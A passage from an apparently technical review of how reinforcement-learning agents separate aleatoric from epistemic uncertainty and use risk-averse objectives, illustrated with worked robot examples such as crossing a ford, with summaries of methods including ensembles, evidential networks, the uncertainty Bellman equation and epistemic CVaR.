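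Seeking out the unknown makes sense in a simulator, where a robot that falls can be restarted. On a real shortcut, it would draw the robot towards the route it knows least about. Many current methods penalise epistemic uncertainty. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* also opposes this, arguing that agents should visit unfamiliar states. However, it classifies variation in training targets caused by the agent's own changing policy as aleatoric, even in a deterministic environment, although a fully informed agent would not face that variation.

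### Other ways to divide the spread

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, had already split the variance differently. Their epistemic part is the variance across networks of each network's mean, and their aleatoric part is the average of the variances within each network. Zhang (2026) uses yet another pair, described below. For the forest track, the three methods give:

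| Method | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and colleagues | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Depeweg and colleagues | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| Zhang | 30 | 7 | 37 |

The disputed 6 is the disagreement about the distribution's shape. Depeweg and colleagues count it as randomness, with good reason. If the true distribution is either A's or B's, its variance is 54 or 6, so the best guess is 30, and neither candidate has a variance of 24. The single-network variance is therefore biased only if one accepts the definition of Clements and colleagues. But the epistemic term in Depeweg and colleagues' split measures only doubt about the mean. It would be zero for two critics with equal means and very different worst cases, which is a serious omission for a risk-averse agent.

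Depeweg and colleagues also give a version based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The epistemic part is the entropy of the pooled prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. They tested this version on models that predict how a system behaves. In one test, where the noise varied from place to place, the epistemic estimate was highest where data were scarce, but the total uncertainty was not. In a simulated problem called wet-chicken, an agent that drifts past the far edge goes back to the start. The epistemic estimate peaked near that edge, although data were scarcer elsewhere, because the behaviour there takes more data to learn. Choosing new data by the epistemic part instead of the total gave better predictions in two of three tests and about the same in the other. The results depended on how the posterior was approximated,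 and some common approximations gave a noticeably different split.

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, applies a third method to local power grids. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which compares two return distributions quantile by quantile. The barycentre is the distribution with the smallest average squared distance to the critics' distributions. For the forest track it is the averaged row, −4, 2 and 8. The epistemic index is the mean squared distance from the critics' distributions to the barycentre, which equals the epistemic term of Clements and colleagues. The aleatoric index is the average variance within each critic's distribution, as in Depeweg and colleagues. Each index is reasonable by itself, but together they count the critics' disagreement about shape twice. During training, Zhang's agent gets a bonus for actions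 with a high epistemic index. In operation, a conventional optimiser takes over when that index is high.

All three epistemic terms are zero when the critics agree, even if their answer is wrong. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding the squared distance between the critics' overall mean and the training target. If the target for the forest track were 8, the epistemic term would rise from 7 to 7 + (8 − 2)² = 43. However, a single target is random, so the added term does not fall to zero even when the mean is exactly right.

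Carrasco-Davis and colleagues use the estimates to choose which stored transitions an agent trains on again. Their priority is ½ log(1 + epistemic/aleatoric), and dividing by the aleatoric part stops noisy transitions from being chosen too often. On 57 Atari games, the method had a higher median score than an otherwise identical ensemble that prioritised transitions by prediction error. This is good evidence that the priority helps learning, but it doesn't show whether the epistemic estimate is accurate.

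*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) sets out four requirements instead of a formula. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as an agent trains longer in an environment, and it should be higher in environments very different from that one. An agent that samples actions from its epistemic distribution should learn faster and cope better with new environments than one that samples from its aleatoric distribution.

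According to Charpentier and colleagues, only evidential networks, in which one network outputs a distribution over possible distributions, meet all four requirements. They say ensembles and dropout meet only the two about choosing actions, because nothing guarantees that the disagreement among their predictions shrinks with data or grows in unfamiliar states. None of the four requirements covers the problem that Clements and colleagues set out to correct, which is that the aleatoric estimate can be inaccurate when data are scarce.

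### Hidden causes and missing kinds of data

The decomposition cannot separate the effect of a hidden cause from chance. On the icy road, critics without temperature data would all learn the same wide distribution, so the formula would count all the variance as aleatoric. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) make the distinction depend on the chosen model, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen did. Calling the variance aleatoric is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that a new sensor would not help.

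Conversely, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some ignorance does not shrink with any amount of the same kind of data. Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be sound or broken, and the robot's training trips never go near it. After a million trips, the robot still has one bit of uncertainty about the bridge. This uncertainty is not aleatoric, because a single look would remove it. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on what data the agent can collect, and an agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot collect more.

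Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty measures. *Position* (2025) considers a predictor that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, each certain of a different answer, like the trick coin with two heads or two tails. The predictor's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain plausible. The variance decomposition measures disagreement, so for a bet that pays 1 or −1 on the trick coin, it gives an epistemic part of 1 and an aleatoric part of 0. This is the more useful result for an agent deciding whether to bet.

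### Are the two estimates really separate?

The strongest empirical challenge to the entropy-based split comes from image classification. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied the split to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For every method, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose and fell together, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports the same problem in another domain, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for one of its models.

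One reply is that the two uncertainties may be correlated in the data itself. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that highly correlated estimates can still be good if ambiguous examples are also rare, and recommends testing whether each estimate stays the same when the other kind of uncertainty changes. Ambiguous images are indeed rarer in ImageNet, but Mucsányi and colleagues had already calculated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. They also got a correlation of only 0.15 by combining an ordinary classifier with a separate method that measures how far an image lies from the training data. The formulas therefore cause much of the overlap.

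Some of the overlap is a mathematical consequence of using few networks. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, find that a finite ensemble cannot produce certain combinations of the two estimates. Suppose two networks predict whether the robot will fall, and their average probability is 5%. They disagree most if one gives 0% and the other 10%. The aleatoric part is then 0.23 bits and the epistemic part 0.05, so the epistemic part cannot be larger than the aleatoric part, even if the networks have learned very little. With twenty networks, one could give 100% and the rest 0%, which would make the uncertainty entirely epistemic. Christensen and colleagues also find that larger ensembles help.

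This limit does not directly apply to return distributions. If one quantile critic puts all its probability on 10 and another on −20, the variance split gives an epistemic part of 225 and an aleatoric part of 0, even with only two networks. The two parts may still overlap for other reasons. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites evidence that the epistemic estimate can vanish as networks grow, so the total increasingly follows the aleatoric part.

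Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be weakly correlated with each other and still be wrong. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains separate parts of a network to estimate each kind. In one set of runs, the correlation between the two estimates was only about 0.2, but the correlation between the epistemic estimate and the model's errors was below 0.03, so the epistemic estimate was a poor measure of the model's ignorance.

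The better test is to compare estimates with a known truth. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) does this for 17 methods. It pairs real input data with artificial outcomes, which makes it possible to compute which functions remain plausible after seeing the data. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the expected extra error from not knowing the true function. For squared error, this is the variance of the plausible functions plus the squared distance between their average and the model's prediction. Most methods tracked the variance more closely than the full quantity because they missed the model's bias, which is the second term.

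The test by Wizgall and colleagues involves predicting numbers, which is closer to a critic's task than classifying images. It also supports the concern of Carrasco-Davis and colleagues about networks that give the same wrong answer. The variance across critics measures how much their predictions differ, so it is a good measure of ignorance only if those predictions differ wherever data are missing.

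### Variance and the lower tail

Even a perfect split of the variance would not be enough for a risk-averse agent, because variance does not distinguish good surprises from bad ones. The ford has a 1% chance of −100. Its mirror image is a path that returns +100 with probability 1% and −1 otherwise. Both have a variance of about 101, and their means are −0.01 and 0.01, so with λ = 0.5 UA-DQN would subtract about 5 from each mean and be almost indifferent between them. Their CVaR at α = 0.05, however, is −19.2 for the ford and −1 for the mirror image.

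The epistemic part has the same weakness. Suppose two critics have 200 quantiles each and differ only in the two lowest, which are −100 in one critic and +1 in the other. The variance between the critics is about 2,550 at those two quantiles and 0 at the rest, so the epistemic part is about 25.5. It would be the same if the critics instead differed only in the two highest quantiles, which were +1 in one and +102 in the other, even though their CVaRs would then be identical. The problem comes from averaging over all the quantiles. Averaging over only the lowest ten avoids it, and gives about 510 for the first pair of critics and 0 for the second.

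A more general remedy is to derive the measure of uncertainty from the decision. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the quantities researchers use them for. They propose starting from a loss function and defining uncertainty as the loss an agent expects from its best choice given its beliefs. Squared error then gives the variance, and logarithmic loss gives the entropy.

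The same recipe applied to the quantile loss at level α gives

α × (mean − CVaR_α)

which responds only to how far the lower tail lies below the mean. At α = 0.05, it is 0.96 for the ford and 0.05 for its mirror image.

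## Whether estimates of ignorance rise in rare states

A robot's data can be incomplete because it has never tried an action, or because it has tried the action many times without meeting a rare outcome. A good estimate of ignorance would be high for a ford the robot has never crossed, and still noticeable after 50 crossings that all returned a reward of +1. Most common methods handle untried actions much better than rare outcomes missing from the data.

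### Bootstrap resampling

An ensemble is informative only if something makes its members differ. With bootstrap resampling, each critic might train on 50 crossings drawn with replacement from the robot's 50, so some crossings repeat and others are left out. The critics then differ wherever the estimate depends heavily on a few observations.

Suppose one of the 50 crossings ended in disaster. A resample leaves it out with probability (49/50)⁵⁰, or 36%. In an ensemble of ten, three or four critics would typically estimate the CVaR at α = 0.05 as +1, and the others would estimate it as −39.4 or lower. This wide disagreement correctly indicates that the robot does not know the disaster rate. But if all 50 crossings returned +1, which happens to 60% of robots, every resample contains only +1. All the critics then estimate a CVaR of +1, and their disagreement is zero regardless of the ensemble's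 size.

Osband and colleagues show the same failure in a small regression problem. Eleven data points are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, and the target is 0 for all of them except the last, where it is 5. Networks that differed only in their initial weights agreed almost everywhere. Networks trained on resampled data disagreed to the right of the last point, because some of the samples left that point out. They hardly disagreed far to the left, where they also had no data, because all the nearby targets were 0.

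### Adding a fixed random network

The remedy proposed by Osband and colleagues is to give each member a second network that training never changes. Member k then outputs

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β p_k(s, a)

where f_k is trainable, p_k keeps its random initial weights, and β sets the scale of the random part. Training adjusts f_k until the sum fits the data. If βp_k is 30 for one member and −20 for another, and the data say +1, the trainable parts become −29 and 21. Where there are no data, nothing makes f_k cancel p_k, so the members' outputs stay apart. Their disagreement therefore reflects how weakly the data constrain the output for a given input.

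For linear models with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. The version adds noise to the targets and penalises large weights in the trainable part. In the simplest case, the agent estimates one mean from n observations with noise variance σ², starting from a prior with variance λ. The variance across members is then

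1 / (n/σ² + 1/λ)

With λ = 900 and σ² = 100, it is 900 before any data and about 2 after 50 observations.

Neural networks have no such guarantee, so the evidence for them is experimental. In one test, an agent descends a grid with N rows, going left or right at each step. Each step right incurs a small penalty, and only an unbroken run to the right earns the reward of 1. An agent that explores at random needs about 2^N episodes to find it. Ensembles of 20 networks with fixed random parts learned the task in time roughly proportional to N³, on grids of up to 60 rows. Ensembles that used only bootstrap resampling did not scale to the larger grids, and neither did ensembles that penalised each member's weights for moving away from their random starting values. On a harder version of a standard pole-balancing task, only the agent with fixed random parts ever earned a positive reward.

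These exploration tests are good evidence that disagreement persists in places the agent has not visited, but they don't cover an unseen disaster in a place it has visited often. After 50 clean crossings, every member with enough capacity fits +1, whatever its random part was. The posterior variance of about 2 in the linear case depends only on the number of crossings and the noise variance, which the designer assumed. If the designer estimated the noise variance from the 50 identical returns, both variances would be zero.

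### Unfamiliar traffic

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) applied the idea to distributional critics in a driving simulator. It trained ten quantile critics, each with its own fixed random network and a random half of the experience. The epistemic estimate is the variance of the critics' ten mean returns. When it exceeds a threshold, a simple backup rule takes over and stops the vehicle before the intersection if there is still room to brake.

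The vehicle is a 12-metre truck that must give way to crossing cars. The cars' preferred speeds lay between 10 and 15 metres per second during training, and Hoel and colleagues raised the maximum in steps to 25 for the test. The truck started near the intersection with a clear view, so the main novelty was the cars' speed. They first tested an ensemble without quantiles. With no threshold, collisions increased sharply as the cars got faster. A strict threshold cut collisions to almost zero, but more runs timed out. A strict threshold also stopped collisions from rising with speed for the full method with quantile critics.

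The results in ordinary traffic bear more directly on rare states:

| Thresholds | Collisions | Mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Moderate aleatoric | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Moderate aleatoric and epistemic | 0.0% | 48.9 s |
| Strict aleatoric | 0.0% | 71.1 s |

The epistemic threshold removed the last collisions and added 1.7 seconds, whereas removing them with a stricter aleatoric threshold added 24 seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that these collisions came from situations the agent had rarely met in training, where the critics still disagreed. This is plausible, but the 0.3% collision rate amounts to only about three runs in each test set of 1,000, and they did not measure the disagreement in those runs.

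Good performance in familiar traffic is weak evidence that the ignorance estimate works. The ensemble without quantiles drove reasonably well in ordinary traffic even with β = 0, which removes the random networks. In fast traffic, a small β or a small ensemble produced too little disagreement for the threshold to detect the danger. The right β also depends on the size of the rewards, and if β is too large, the trainable networks have difficulty cancelling the random ones.

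Two features of the test limit what it shows for risk-averse agents. First, a car's speed is part of the critics' input, so a fast car looks unfamiliar, but the ford looks the same on the day the current sweeps the robot away. Second, the epistemic estimate covers only the mean, and the aleatoric estimate is the variance of the averaged quantiles. The forest track would therefore score 1 for ignorance and 24 for randomness, and the remaining 6, the disagreement about shape, would count towards neither threshold.

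### Critics that store returns differently

Critics can also be made to differ by storing the return distribution in different forms. Each training step fits the target distribution to the form its critic can store, an operation called projection. *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines critics with different projections and uses their errors to guide exploration. Zanger (2026) argues in the dissertation *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the projection strongly affects how a network generalises. Critics with different projections should therefore differ more usefully in unfamiliar states than copies of one design. Zanger reports that small mixed ensembles explored difficult environments better than larger uniform ones.

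Some of this disagreement does not go away with more data. With unlimited data about the ford, a categorical critic whose grid includes −100 and +1 learns the 1% chance of disaster and gives a CVaR of −19.2, but a quantile critic with 32 quantiles is too coarse to represent the disaster and gives +1. The gap is a useful warning, but it comes from the quantile critic's limited resolution. After 50 crossings without a disaster, both critics fit +1 exactly, so there is no gap to warn of the risk.

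### Counting the evidence

A method can account for a disaster that has never happened only if it gives the disaster some probability before the data arrive. The Bayesian categorical critic of Antonov and Dayan does this through its starting weights, which define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of probabilities. With a starting weight of 1 on each of the ford's two outcomes, the expected disaster rate after 50 clean crossings is 1.9%, with a standard deviation that is also 1.9%. After 5,000 clean crossings, both figures are about 0.02%, so the estimate of ignorance shrinks with experience, as it should.

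The level of the estimate, though, depends on the starting weights. The table shows the CVaR at α = 0.05 computed from the expected probabilities:

| Starting weight on each outcome | After 50 clean crossings | After 5,000 clean crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.0 | +0.96 |
| 1 | −37.8 | +0.60 |
| 10 | −100 | −3.0 |

The true value is −19.2. With 50 crossings, the choice of prior moves the estimate across nearly the whole possible range, but it matters much less with 5,000.

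The grid can also act as a prior. Antonov and Dayan's algorithm keeps every weight at 1 or more, and the best grid they found in tuning had 12 return values. If the ford's grid had 12 evenly spaced values from −100 to +1, then after 50 clean crossings 11 of the 62 units of weight would still lie on returns the robot has never seen, and the CVaR would be about −90. Refining the grid to represent returns more precisely would also make the robot more pessimistic.

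Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, aim for something like a count from a single neural network. Their method, CEQR-DQN, uses evidential learning, in which a network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances. Besides the predicted mean, the parameters are v, a and b, and the basic formulas are

aleatoric variance = b/(a − 1)

epistemic variance = b/(v(a − 1))

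The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by v, which acts as a count of observations. If the aleatoric variance is 100 and v is 50, the epistemic variance is 2.

But v is an output of the network, and training does not force it to match the actual number of visits. As with an ordinary critic, copying the data a hundred times would leave the best value of v unchanged. The loss penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, but only where there are data to test them. In a state the agent has never visited, v depends on how the network generalises. It generalised well in a one-dimensional example, where Stutts and colleagues trained on inputs between −3 and 3 and the epistemic estimate rose steeply outside that range.

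CEQR-DQN also borrows from conformal calibration. The standard technique takes data that the model has not trained on, measures how often the true values fall inside the model's predicted intervals, and adjusts the intervals until they cover a chosen share, such as 90%. Stutts and colleagues instead add terms to the training loss that push the intervals towards 90% coverage of the training targets. They acknowledge that the usual coverage guarantee may fail in reinforcement learning, because it assumes that new situations resemble the calibration data, and an exploring agent keeps reaching unfamiliar ones. In their one-dimensional example, coverage fell below 90% when the test included unfamiliar inputs.

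Even a valid coverage guarantee would not help much with rare events, because coverage is averaged over all the data. If 1% of the data comes from rarely visited states, the intervals could be wrong in every one of those states and still cover 90% of the data overall. At the ford, an interval that contains only +1 covers 99% of all crossings.

Stutts and colleagues compared CEQR-DQN with UA-DQN, the two-network agent of Clements and colleagues, on the five simplified Atari games of MinAtar, using 25 random seeds. CEQR-DQN's best episode scores were 1.7 to 2.1 times as high as UA-DQN's in four games and slightly lower in the fifth. They switched off a MinAtar feature that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random, which removed one source of aleatoric uncertainty. The scores suggest that CEQR-DQN's estimates of ignorance are useful for exploration, but nobody checked them against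 the agent's actual errors in rarely visited states.

### Ignorance about later steps

An agent can predict the next step perfectly and still be uncertain about what follows. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) calls uncertainty about the immediate step "myopic" and uncertainty about the long-run return "value uncertainty". Random network distillation, a popular measure of novelty, is myopic. It trains one network to imitate a fixed random network on the states visited so far and uses the remaining error as the novelty score. After the robot has driven to the riverbank thousands of times, the score for that drive is close to zero, even if the robot has never crossed the ford that comes next.

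An ensemble can pass ignorance back to earlier states if each critic learns from its own estimates. Suppose two critics start with values of −10 and +10 for the ford, and the drive earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, their estimates for the drive settle at −8 and 10. If both critics instead learn from their average estimate for the ford, which is 0, they both settle at 1 and their disagreement disappears. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) states that the uncertainty of a value learned from bootstrapped targets has to include the uncertainty of the targets.

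Zanger and colleagues get the same effect without an ensemble. They take a fixed random network g and invent a reward for which g would be the correct value function:

r_g = g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′)

A second network u learns values from this invented reward by bootstrapping as usual, and the squared difference between u and g is the uncertainty estimate. If g is 3 for the drive and −5 for the ford, the invented reward for the drive is 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5. If u starts at 2 for the ford, it learns 7.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 9.3 for the drive. The squared error is 49 for the ford and 39.69 for the drive, which is γ² times as large. If the robot had data on the ford and everything after it, u could recover g and both errors would vanish. Zanger and colleagues prove that for infinitely wide networks these errors match the variance of an ensemble. In tests where agents had to turn down tasks they could not perform,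 the method did about as well as large ensembles with much less computation.

The uncertainty Bellman equation does the propagation explicitly. The ordinary Bellman equation says that the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, write a similar equation for variance. With a discount factor, it is

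u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² E[u(s′, a′)]

where ν is the local uncertainty about the current step, and the expectation uses the average transition probabilities under the posterior. Under standard assumptions, ν is at most a constant divided by the number of visits. If the constant is 100, 5,000 drives and 50 crossings give local uncertainties of 0.02 for the drive and 2 for the ford. The total for the drive is 0.02 + 0.81 × 2 = 1.64, nearly all of which comes from the ford.

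The equation adds variances because adding standard deviations overstates the total uncertainty. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare an action with one random reward to an action that leads through a chain of ten smaller random rewards with the same total variance. Many exploration methods give a bonus at each step in proportion to its standard deviation. Over the chain, the bonuses total √10, or about 3.2, times the true uncertainty, so the agent keeps trying the chain long after it should have stopped.

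O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that u is at least the posterior variance of the value if the agent cannot revisit a state within an episode and mean rewards lie in a known range. The bound can be very loose. If being swept away is one of two possible next states and no value exceeds 100 in size, 50 crossings give a variance bound of 2 × 100²/50 = 400, or a standard deviation of 20. The Dirichlet posterior with weights of 51 and 1 gives a standard deviation of about 1.9. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) derives a tighter equation than an earlier bound of this type and attributes the gap to aleatoric uncertainty about the next state's value.

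O'Donoghue and colleagues call their method a heuristic when it is used with neural networks, because it then breaks several assumptions of the proof. It still beat random exploration on 51 of 57 Atari games. This version replaces the visit count with a measure of how familiar the features in the network's last layer are, and ignores any uncertainty about the features themselves. The measure helps when a state differs from familiar ones only in irrelevant ways. But if the network has not learned to distinguish high water from low, the method will treat the ford in flood as well known.

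When the Bayesian categorical critic updates a state from the next one, it uses only the next state's expected probabilities. A next state with weights of 1 and 1 therefore produces the same update as one with weights of 1,000 and 1,000, although the second state's probabilities are known far more precisely.

### Where there are no data

For a ford that the robot has never crossed, all these estimates come from choices made before it set out. With fixed random networks, the disagreement depends largely on β, and no observation can show that β is wrong. With a Dirichlet distribution, the estimate depends on the starting weights, and with an evidential network, it depends on how the architecture and initial weights lead the network to generalise. In the uncertainty Bellman equation, a next state with zero posterior probability contributes no uncertainty, so if the prior rules out being swept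 away, the estimate will never include it.

Zanger notes that specifying a prior over the millions of parameters in a neural network is complex and often counterintuitive. Osband and colleagues drew their priors at random and left open which kinds work best. Antonov and Dayan could avoid the problem because they had generated the environments themselves. They started their agents from the average of the true optimal return distributions in 1,000 sampled environments, which a real robot's designer could not do.

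A designer could still include the worst return the robot could get among the possible outcomes of every action. But if the prior were the same for all actions, the robot would be as wary of a pavement as of a ford when it had tried neither. It could distinguish them before its first attempt only with knowledge of rivers and pavements from people or other robots' data.

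## Objectives averse only to ignorance of the environment

An agent with a posterior over environments can guard against its own ignorance by computing a policy's expected return in each one and giving extra weight to those where it is low. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis argue that this suits applications such as autonomous driving, where the systems are nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information.

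### The worst 5% of environments

One of their objectives, Bayesian epistemic CVaR, averages the expected return over the worst α share of the posterior:

C_α = E_ξ[ E_μ[R] | E_μ[R] ≤ ν_α ]

where ν_α is the α quantile of the expected return under the belief ξ. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe these as the least likely environments, but the formula selects those with the lowest expected return, which may be quite likely.

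Take the ford after 50 crossings without a disaster. If the probability of disaster is p, the expected return of a crossing is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−100) = 1 − 101p

The probability of 50 clean crossings is (1 − p)⁵⁰, so a uniform prior on p gives a posterior density of 51(1 − p)⁵⁰, the density of the Beta(1, 51) distribution. Its mean is 1/52, or 1.9%, which corresponds to an expected return of −0.9.

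The worst environments are those with the highest p. The posterior probability that p exceeds x is (1 − x)⁵¹, which equals 0.05 when x = 1 − 0.05^(1/51) = 0.057. The worst 5% of the posterior therefore covers all disaster rates above 5.7%. Among these, the mean of 1 − p is

∫ₓ¹ (1 − p) × 51(1 − p)⁵⁰ dp / (1 − x)⁵¹ = (51/52)(1 − x) = 0.925

The mean disaster rate is then about 7.5%, and the epistemic CVaR is 1 − 101 × 0.0752 = −6.6. A distributional critic fitted to the same crossings gives +1. After 5,000 crossings without a disaster, the epistemic CVaR rises to +0.92, so the objective becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates.

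An objective that also guarded against the randomness of each crossing would give much lower values, −37.8 for the pooled distribution and −100 for the worst 5% at both levels. The epistemic objective ignores that randomness even when it is dangerous. If the robot has crossed so often that it knows the disaster rate is exactly 1%, the posterior contains a single environment and the epistemic CVaR equals the mean of −0.01, although the worst 5% of crossings still average −19.2. The robot would choose this ford over a path that always returns −0.02. It would slightly prefer to this ford one where disasters were a hundred times rarer and a hundred times worse, since the mean there is −0.0001.

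### Exponential utility over environments

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis mainly use the exponential utility, applied to the expected return in each environment. The certainty equivalent is

(1/β) log ∫ exp(β E_μ[R]) dξ(μ)

For β near zero, this is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance of the expected return across environments. The shortcut's expected return has mean 7 and variance 36 across environments, so at β = −0.1 the approximation gives 5.2, while the exact value is 4.7. As β becomes more negative, the value falls towards −5, the expected return if the shortcut is unsafe.

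The first algorithm is for small problems with a finite set of environments, and it keeps a separate table of action values for each one. At every state, it applies the utility to each environment's value, averages the results over the belief and picks the action with the highest average. It then updates each environment's table to reflect that choice, and repeats until nothing changes. For the single choice between the shortcut and the road, this comes down to comparing 4.7 with 6, so it picks the road.

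The method is approximate because it uses the same belief at every state, even though reaching a state can be evidence about the environment.

The second algorithm trains a neural network policy by gradient ascent. It samples environments from the belief, simulates the policy in each and averages the ordinary policy gradients with weights proportional to exp(β E_μ[R]). With β = −0.1, the unsafe version of the shortcut gets 53% of the weight, although its posterior probability is 20%. Each expected return must be estimated from many simulated runs, because with a single run the exponential would apply to that run's return, and the weights would depend on randomness as well as ignorance.

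Risk aversion helped little in the experiments. In a small grid world, an agent lost 10 points and its attempt ended if it entered water, and it lost 0.1 points for every other move. Over about a hundred runs, the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents performed almost identically, with a small difference in how often they fell into the water, while risk-seeking agents did worse.

In the second experiment, an investor decided when to take an option whose value rose or fell sharply at each step. The chance of a rise was 45%, 65% or 85%, depending on the environment. Agents trained with CVaR or with β = −0.001 were too cautious, while those trained with β = −0.01 or −0.1 behaved much like risk-neutral agents. A more negative β should make an agent more cautious, so this pattern probably reflects noisy training. The results show that the algorithms run, but they are weak evidence that the objective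 improves decisions.

### Percentiles, soft robustness and the worst case

An older approach replaces the average over the worst environments with a threshold. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, choose the policy with the highest y such that its expected return is at least y with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. For the ford at δ = 0.05, the threshold is a disaster rate of 5.7%, so y = −4.8.

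Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, object that the percentile ignores the mean and, like any value at risk, everything beyond the threshold. For the shortcut, y is −5 if δ is slightly below 0.2 and 10 if it is slightly above. Lobo and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − λ) × mean + λ × CVaR_α

where both terms apply to the expected return across environments, and λ sets the weight on the bad ones. For the shortcut with λ = 1, the CVaR is 10 − 3/α for any α of at least 0.2, so the robot prefers the road, worth 6, unless α exceeds 0.75.

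The ford's values under the different objectives are:

| Objective | After 50 clean crossings | After 5,000 clean crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over environments | −0.9 | +0.98 |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.1 | −1.1 | +0.98 |
| Soft-robust, λ = 0.5, α = 0.05 | −3.8 | +0.95 |
| Percentile, δ = 0.05 | −4.8 | +0.94 |
| Epistemic CVaR, α = 0.05 | −6.6 | +0.92 |
| Worst possible environment | −100 | −100 |

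The last row is the limit of epistemic CVaR as α approaches 0. CVaR is equivalent to letting an adversary reweight the posterior without raising any environment's probability by more than a factor of 1/α. This cap is 20 at α = 0.05 and disappears as α approaches 0. With a uniform prior, the posterior always gives some probability to disaster rates close to 100%, so the worst case stays at −100 however many crossings succeed.

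Robust planning therefore usually restricts the worst case to a set of plausible environments. If the set includes disaster rates up to 5.7%, robust planning gives −4.8 for the ford, the same as the percentile. But when several probabilities are uncertain, the set can be too pessimistic. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with three outcomes that pay 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with weights 10, 10 and 1, and δ is 0.2. A standard set built around the average probabilities gives a worst-case reward of 0.025. The exact percentile is about 0.15, because the probability of the bad outcome has a Beta(1, 20) distribution and exceeds 7.7% with probability 0.2. The standard set is larger than necessary because it also covers shifts between the two good outcomes, which don't affect the expected reward.

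Lobo and colleagues also address the overestimation that comes from choosing the policy with the highest estimated value. They prove that this bias vanishes on average if the agent maximises the mean over environments (λ = 0) and the true environment comes from the prior. With λ above 0, the policy does, on average, at least as well as predicted. In a test with five states and three actions, planning with the observed transition frequencies clearly overestimated the policy's value, and averaging over the posterior removed the bias. The guarantee depends on the prior, so it would not protect a robot whose prior made river disasters too unlikely.

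In a simulated pest-control problem, Lobo and colleagues built a posterior from 300 observed transitions. The policy optimized for the average environment had the highest mean profit but a substantial chance of losing more than $5,000. A robust method that targeted the percentile reduced the risk, but it still did not account for the worst losses and earned less on average. The soft-robust policies gave better trade-offs between average profit and the risk of large losses.

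A second test, on simulated cancer treatment, gave less clear results. On the 100 posterior samples used for training, a larger λ improved the result in the worst 10% of environments, as intended. This trend did not fully hold on 50 new samples, where the worst 10% is only five environments. Tail estimates need many samples, whether of environments or of returns.

### One fixed environment or a new one at every step

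Suppose the robot plans a hundred crossings, with no discounting. If the ford has one fixed but unknown disaster rate p, the total expected return is 100(1 − 101p), and its average over the worst 5% of the posterior is −659. If every crossing drew a new rate from the posterior, high and low rates would largely cancel, and the worst 5% would average about −136. A real ford's disaster rate persists from one crossing to the next, so the second model understates the risk of misjudging that rate.

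*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice between modeling the environment as fixed and modeling it as changing also determines how an agent can plan. The paper calls these models "static" and "resampled".

Their example has two states, Start and End. Each step from Start pays 1. The agent then stays in Start with probability X or moves to End, where it earns nothing more. X is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is ½. For a given X, the expected return from Start is 1 + X/2 + (X/2)² + … = 1/(1 − X/2). If X is fixed, averaging over its possible values gives

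V = ∫₀¹ 1/(1 − x/2) dx = 2 log 2 ≈ 1.386

Dynamic programming instead calculates values by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly. Since X averages ½, the right-hand side of that equation is

1 + ½ × ½ × V = 1 + (log 2)/2 ≈ 1.347

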